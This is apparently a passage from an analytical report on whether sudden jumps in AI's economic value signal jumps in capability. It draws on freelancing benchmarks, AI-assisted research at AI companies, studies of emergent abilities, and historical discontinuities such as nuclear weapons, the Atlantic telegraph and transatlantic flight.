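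The score rose steeply but didn't jump, even with all-or-nothing scoring. AI met the standard on a few more projects at a time, as AI Impacts would expect. If all the projects had needed the same level of ability, the score would have stayed near zero and then shot up. Some of the rise came from better software around the models and a second AI agent that criticised the work before delivery.

Success on one project in six isn't yet worth much to a client who can't tell which projects will succeed. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much and a success saved the average freelancer's fee of $600, the client would gain $450 from a success and lose $150 on a failure. By the formula L/(G + L), Fable 5 would need to succeed 25 per cent of the time to break even. Opus 4.8, with a limit of $50, would need to succeed 8.3 per cent of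 the time, which is almost exactly what it achieved. Many attempts cost less than the limit, which lowers these break-even rates, but the cost of checking every result raises them.

Clients can't use a project's length to decide whether to give it to AI. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that AI fails more often at work that takes people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in these projects. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

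AI could not do the checking either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3 per cent. A firm that relied on this judge would send customers about two bad projects for every good one.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that progress on tests like this should track real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can automate a whole profession.

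### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have the newest models and can use them for as much of their own work as they choose. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks whose outcome was unclear, and it doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, since a one-line correction counts the same as an hour's work.

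Automation can be valuable even when it needs frequent human help, as the remote helpers for driverless taxis showed. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, so the average person was in effect supervising about three agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, as much as many salaries. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, but when computers are scarce it gives up sales to let its staff use them, so it probably considers the agents valuable even though they can't yet work alone.

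But OpenAI is not producing research four times as fast. It warns that its overall progress probably won't keep up with measures like these, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of its researchers' time and because computing power is limited.

Anthropic reports an even faster change in how it uses AI. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings made by its own models.

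Over the same period, AI had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's speed. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This constraint, which also appeared in He and colleagues' study, is one reason the effect was not larger.

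A large change in who leads research work can come with only a modest change in speed. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest, but supervision and waiting for experiments lower it.

This could be a threshold in use but not in value, as when the insurer dropped its reviewer at the point where both options were worth the same. The definition of leading may also exaggerate the change. Researchers who used to write a plan for Claude to carry out might now approve a plan that Claude writes. If many teams made that small change within a few months, Anthropic's figure would jump even if the work had barely sped up. The figure also started near zero, which makes any growth look large.

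Six months is a short time, though, and the value may still come. The developers He and colleagues studied needed nine months with AI to double their output. If Anthropic's speed follows Amdahl's law, and Claude needs almost no human time for the work it leads, research would go about twice as fast when Claude leads half of it and four times as fast when it leads three-quarters. If research instead stayed less than twice as fast until people did almost none of it, and then sped up sharply, that would be the best evidence so far for premises 2 and 3.

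The AI Futures Project expects a smoother path, in which programmers become much more productive before companies can do without them. In the median estimates of one of its forecasters, AI already doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, and will make it 20 times as fast by the time the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He assumes that the gain beyond ordinary human speed doubles every five months, so reaching that point would take about 21 months.

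## Whether a jump in value implies a jump in capability

A sudden jump in the value of AI doesn't prove a sudden jump in its capability, because value can jump when steadily rising capability crosses a threshold. If Anthropic's research became four times as fast in the month its staff stepped back, its models might have suddenly become far more capable, but they might also have improved steadily until they could do the work without the staff.

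Under the licensing rule, if the AI's reliability rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month, the insurer's profit still jumps by 21 per claim in the month the AI reaches the legal standard of 99 per cent. Let capability at time t be c(t) = t, and let its value V(c) be 0 below the threshold c* and 1 from c* upwards. Value then jumps from 0 to 1 at time c*, although capability rises at a constant rate.

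A jump in capability does not imply a jump in value either. If the AI's reliability jumped from 40 to 69 per cent, the insurer's profit would stay at 40 per claim, because a human clerk would still be its best option.

### Sudden scores from gradual progress

AI researchers have had a similar argument about test scores. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that the researchers' choice of scoring made the abilities look sudden.

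An exact-match test of addition, for example, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. According to Quanta Magazine, measures that gave partial credit showed that larger models got steadily more of the digits right. If the chances of getting each digit right are multiplied, as in the 20-step claim, a model that gets 70 per cent of digits right would get only 3 per cent of ten-digit answers right, and one that gets 95 per cent of digits right would get 60 per cent.

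Any pass mark can turn a gradual improvement into a jump in results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score z that rises gradually with a model's size s, so that z = a log s + b, and a test whose result is 1 if z is above the pass mark and 0 otherwise. The result jumps at the pass mark even though z rises smoothly. If the hidden score varies from one attempt to the next, the pass rate rises steeply rather than jumping. With a pass mark of 50 and a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 2, raising the average score from 46 to 54 raises the pass rate from 2 to 98 per cent.

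A customer who needs correct sums cares about exact matches, so the sudden rise in the exact-match score reflects a real jump in the model's value to her. But it doesn't imply an equally sudden change inside the model.

Later research found that some of the suddenness is real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests by the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any amount. Performance still improved only once the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. That looks more like a change in slope than a jump, but all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models' results formed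 separate clusters of success and failure, even on a continuous measure.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside small language models as they trained. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model, less than 1 per cent of the training run apart. At that point the model had learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the later version's ability.

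In one study, each model learned a given skill at a different point in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, much as total savings rise smoothly when a thousand employers each replace a worker on a different day. So a single skill can arrive suddenly without any jump in general ability. The study is weak evidence about something as broad as doing a whole job, because its largest model had only 410 million parameters and the skills were narrow.

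People also disagree about what counts as sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that the reported abilities disappear under other measures, and criticises a common test for them. The test divides the total gain in score by the median gain from one model size to the next. If four successively larger models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

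*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It adds that researchers still can't tell which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

Even when progress is smooth, it can be hard to predict when scores will suddenly change. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 35 per cent will choose it if the three wrong answers get 25, 20 and 20 per cent, but not if one of them gets 45. A payoff threshold can be just as hard to locate, because it may also depend on something besides the system's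 own ability, such as a rival's strength.

### How a threshold can cause a leap

A jump in value can cause a jump in capability even if it isn't evidence of one. In the gun example from AI Impacts, guns become a hundred times more useful once bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second, and other gains in speed matter little. If today's guns reach only 100, manufacturers have a strong reason to try to jump straight to 500.

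Suppose an ordinary gun costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to its buyer. A 500-metre gun is worth $10,000 but would cost $80,000 to make today, and that cost halves every three years. Manufacturers wait about nine years, until the cost has fallen to just under $10,000. The new gun is then worth $20 more than it costs, the same margin as the old one. Value net of cost doesn't jump when they switch, although it rises quickly afterwards, to about $5,000 per gun three years later.

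The record speed does jump when the new gun arrives. If ordinary guns had been gaining 5 metres per second a year, the record would have reached 145 metres per second by then. The new gun takes it past 500, which is about 70 years of progress at the old rate. The jump happened because the payoff threshold made guns with speeds between 145 and 500 not worth building.

Grace (2015) explains in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that if projects get a little cheaper every year, a project that is a great deal this year was already a good deal last year, so somebody should have done it then. New technology can therefore be suddenly very good only if it is also very expensive.

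Competition can use up the gain earlier, during development. If the first company to build the gun will earn $10 billion and five companies have equal chances, each may spend up to $2 billion trying, and if all of them do, they spend the entire prize. The winner's profit still jumps, but the industry as a whole gains nothing.

Customers pay billions for AI that can't fully replace anyone, whereas nobody buys a 300-metre gun. Developers therefore have good reason to release each intermediate model and no reason to skip to the threshold. The more partial automation pays, the less likely a payoff threshold is to cause a leap in capability.

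### When spending doesn't absorb the gain

AI Impacts describes its reply as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The reply can fail in several ways, even when applied to the gun.

Manufacturers can't aim for a threshold they don't know about. If they discover the advantage of 500 metres per second only after the cost has fallen to $1,000, net value per gun jumps from $20 to $9,000. Many people expect AI to become extremely valuable once it can replace workers, but nobody knows exactly which improvement will make that possible, so developers can spend more on AI in general but can't concentrate their money on that improvement.

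Spending more also doesn't always speed up development. If the gun needs a steel that takes 15 years to age, the cost will have fallen to $2,500 by the time the first gun is ready, and net value will jump to $7,500. Similarly, AI developers can't shorten a year-long trial of whether an agent does a year's work well by buying more computers.

A third problem arises when competitors can copy the gun, so that its maker can charge only $625. The maker then waits 21 years for the cost to fall that far, and buyers suddenly gain more than $9,000 on each gun. AI developers may be in this position if close competitors force prices down. Their customers could then see large and sudden gains even though the developers' own profits would not jump.

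Finally, AI Impacts' example treats each gun as expensive. Suppose instead that the design costs $9.9 billion once, and each copy costs $100. If an army buys a million guns worth $10,000 each, the project only breaks even. But the next gun still costs $100 and is worth $10,000, so the gain looks enormous if you ignore the money already spent. AI is closer to this case, because developers pay for training once and can then run many copies, though each copy still costs money to run.

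A country that spent everything it had on new guns can still fire them, so their cost hardly reassures its opponent in a conflict. AI Impacts' reply is therefore strongest as an explanation of why developers' returns might not jump, and much weaker as an argument about customers' gains or military power.

### What AI investors are paying for

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it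 bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). These two companies now plan to invest more than all four did in 2025.

Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. But if all $725 billion went into AI equipment that lasts five years, and investors wanted a return of 10 per cent a year, the equipment would have to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of at most about $135 billion in September, before any costs, so investors are clearly paying for income that hasn't arrived yet.

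They needn't expect full replacement, though. An income of $190 billion is only 0.4 per cent of the world's $50 trillion wage bill, and partial automation could produce that much if revenue keeps growing at roughly its recent pace. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, also said even $220 billion wouldn't buy enough capacity to meet demand, which suggests much of the spending is for customers who are already waiting.

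The spending is also small compared with what full replacement might earn. If AI companies could keep a tenth of the world's wage bill as profit for five years, that would be worth about $19 trillion today at the same 10 per cent return. Someone who cared only about that outcome would pay $725 billion for a 4 per cent chance of it. So we can't tell from total spending how much of the expected gain investors have priced in. They have priced in only a little if full replacement is likely and profitable, but perhaps all of it if full replacement is unlikely.

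The spending less than doubled between 2025 and the early plans for 2026, far short of the tenfold rise in one year that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. The Epoch index has also stayed on its trend. So far, investors have responded to AI's growing value by spending steadily more, which can make capability rise quickly without a jump.

### Jumps in the history of technology

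AI Impacts' survey of 38 technological trends is the broadest evidence on how often progress jumps. AI Impacts counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and another 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The kind of measure matters a lot. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are good to have but aren't the technology's purpose, from measures of how well it serves that purpose.

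| Measure | Trends | Discontinuities over 10 years | Discontinuities over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Performance had very few jumps, which fits the idea that people who care about a measure find many small ways to improve it. But six trends is a small sample, and AI Impacts chose them because they looked likely to jump. AI Impacts had even fewer measures of value net of cost, such as the price of books or explosive power per dollar, and its data on those were poor. The survey is therefore much better evidence about capability than about value.

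*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average rate at about one large, robust discontinuity per trend every thousand years, which would mean a 1 per cent chance in any given decade if AI were an average trend. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies over their whole histories. A jump just when AI reaches human level must be less likely than a jump at some point in its history, unless there is a special reason for it to come then.

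Large jumps are still important when they happen. Grace found that they accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nuclear weapons seem an obvious example of a threshold.

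Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the leap mostly to physics. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and the need for a critical mass ruled out weak early versions. Even if people had spent a little on research every year for centuries, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones. One reader objected that engineers can make nuclear weapons with very small explosions. Another replied that such weapons are still powerful for their weight, and that what matters is whether a weak one would have been much easier to build first.

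Explosive power per dollar showed no such leap. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. By 1946 an additional nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including its share of development costs. A later American plan brought this down to roughly $400. The TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figures cover whole weapons, so the comparison makes nuclear weapons look like worse value than they were. It also leaves out the cost of aircraft, and one nuclear weapon needs far fewer of them than the equivalent load of ordinary bombs.

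Nuclear weapons resemble the gun in that spending seems to have absorbed the gain, but nobody had been waiting for their cost to fall, because few physicists thought they were possible before about 1939. As soon as governments took the idea seriously, the weapons seemed worth a sizeable share of national income. Grace guesses that America then paid to get them sooner, up to the point where they were about as cost-effective as older weapons. If so, capability would have jumped whatever anyone spent, and the spending hid the gain in value.

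Power per dollar also isn't what a country at war cares about most. Grace suggests that the effect on its chance of winning would be a better measure, but hasn't tried to estimate it. Nuclear weapons are good evidence that capability can jump without a jump in value for money, but they don't show that strategic value rose smoothly.

### Crossing the Atlantic

The transatlantic telegraph comes closer to a pure payoff threshold, because a cable that stops a mile short of the shore carries no messages. Telegraphs already worked on land, but messages between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. The first cable, in 1858, sent 98 words in 16 hours. At that rate, a 25-word message took about four hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts this as 2,085 years of progress at once for a 140-character message. That cable failed within weeks, and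 its replacement in 1866 added a jump of 1,335 years.

The effort reply predicts that investors would have rushed to replace the first cable, since they knew what a working one would do. The replacement took eight years, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts and kept raising money after each failure. In the 1865 attempt, the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it broke and its end was lost at sea. People may hesitate to fund work toward a known threshold if they get nothing for nearly reaching it.

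Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't matter for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the 1,600 miles or so across it. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years ahead of the trend for ships. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, its top speed of about 30 miles per hour would have put it only six years ahead of that trend.

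Sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed therefore appeared in the Atlantic record in a single day. AI Impacts' record of airspeeds for aircraft in general has no jump of more than ten years until 1956. This resembles AI Impacts' argument about uneven skills, that a system's weakest ability hides how good the others have become. The flight also had an artificial payoff threshold because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the first crossing. Several teams competed for it after the First World War. The wider economic value came more slowly, and regular passenger flights across the North Atlantic didn't begin until 1939.

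### Broad and narrow measures

The telegraph's jump disappears if we measure communication more broadly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies how much information a system can carry by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015. The first Atlantic cable carried so little information that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts says the page contains errors that probably don't affect this conclusion.

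AI Impacts expects narrower measures to be jumpier in general. For example, miles travelled per dollar should be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for all scooters, and jumpier for all scooters than for all transport. A critic can fairly object that this makes it too easy to explain jumps away by changing the measure. If power per kilogram jumps, one can switch to power per dollar, and if a measure of messages sent across the Atlantic jumps, one can include every message sent on land.

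A broader measure isn't always smoother, either. Grace points out that if the altitude record for rockets starts below the record for other machines but rises faster, it can be smooth while the record for all machines suddenly starts rising faster on the day rockets overtake the rest. The broader record then has a kink rather than a jump. At the human-competition threshold, AI's own progress could in the same way be smooth and still cause a sudden change in how fast the best available worker, human or machine, is improving.

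The right measure depends on who is affected. A London cotton merchant who wanted that morning's New York price cared about short messages across the Atlantic, so the jump was real for him. A historian of the world economy would find the broad measure more useful. An analyst should choose the measure before looking at the data, because afterwards it is usually possible to find one that shows whatever shape the analyst wants.

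### What a forecaster can infer

A sudden rise in AI's value should make a forecaster somewhat more confident that capability has jumped. Suppose, for illustration, that capability jumps in 2 per cent of years, and value jumps in half of those years. Value also jumps in 5 per cent of the other years, because of new licences, shortages or payoff thresholds. The chance that capability jumped is then about 17 per cent in a year when value jumped, and about 1 per cent in a year when it didn't. So a jump in value can be strong evidence of a jump in capability and still leave a smooth rise more likely.

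The forecaster can learn more by giving the same tests, with partial credit where possible, to systems from just before and just after the rise in value. If their scores differ no more than usual, the rise was probably caused by a threshold, a change in price or a change in the rules. A jump on many continuous measures at once would suggest a jump in capability.

A jump may also bring faster progress afterwards. Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and it mostly concerns technical measures. Still, a sudden rise in AI's value would bring developers more money for research, so it could speed up progress in capability even if that progress had not sped up beforehand.

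Some jumps can be predicted from underlying trends. To cross the Atlantic, a ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times faster than the aeroplanes of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast a jump in the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean as soon as rockets had the range. That jump came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957 and equalled about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster could similarly track AI's progress on the abilities that still keep people in a job, such as noticing one's own mistakes, instead of waiting for the job to disappear.

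The absence of a jump in value is only weak evidence that capability has stopped improving. Between 1903 and 1919, aeroplanes became about four times as fast without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. AI's revenue so far also can't rule out a payoff threshold at a higher level of capability, just as a crew whose boat has a range of 40 kilometres can't tell from its earnings how far away the next island is.
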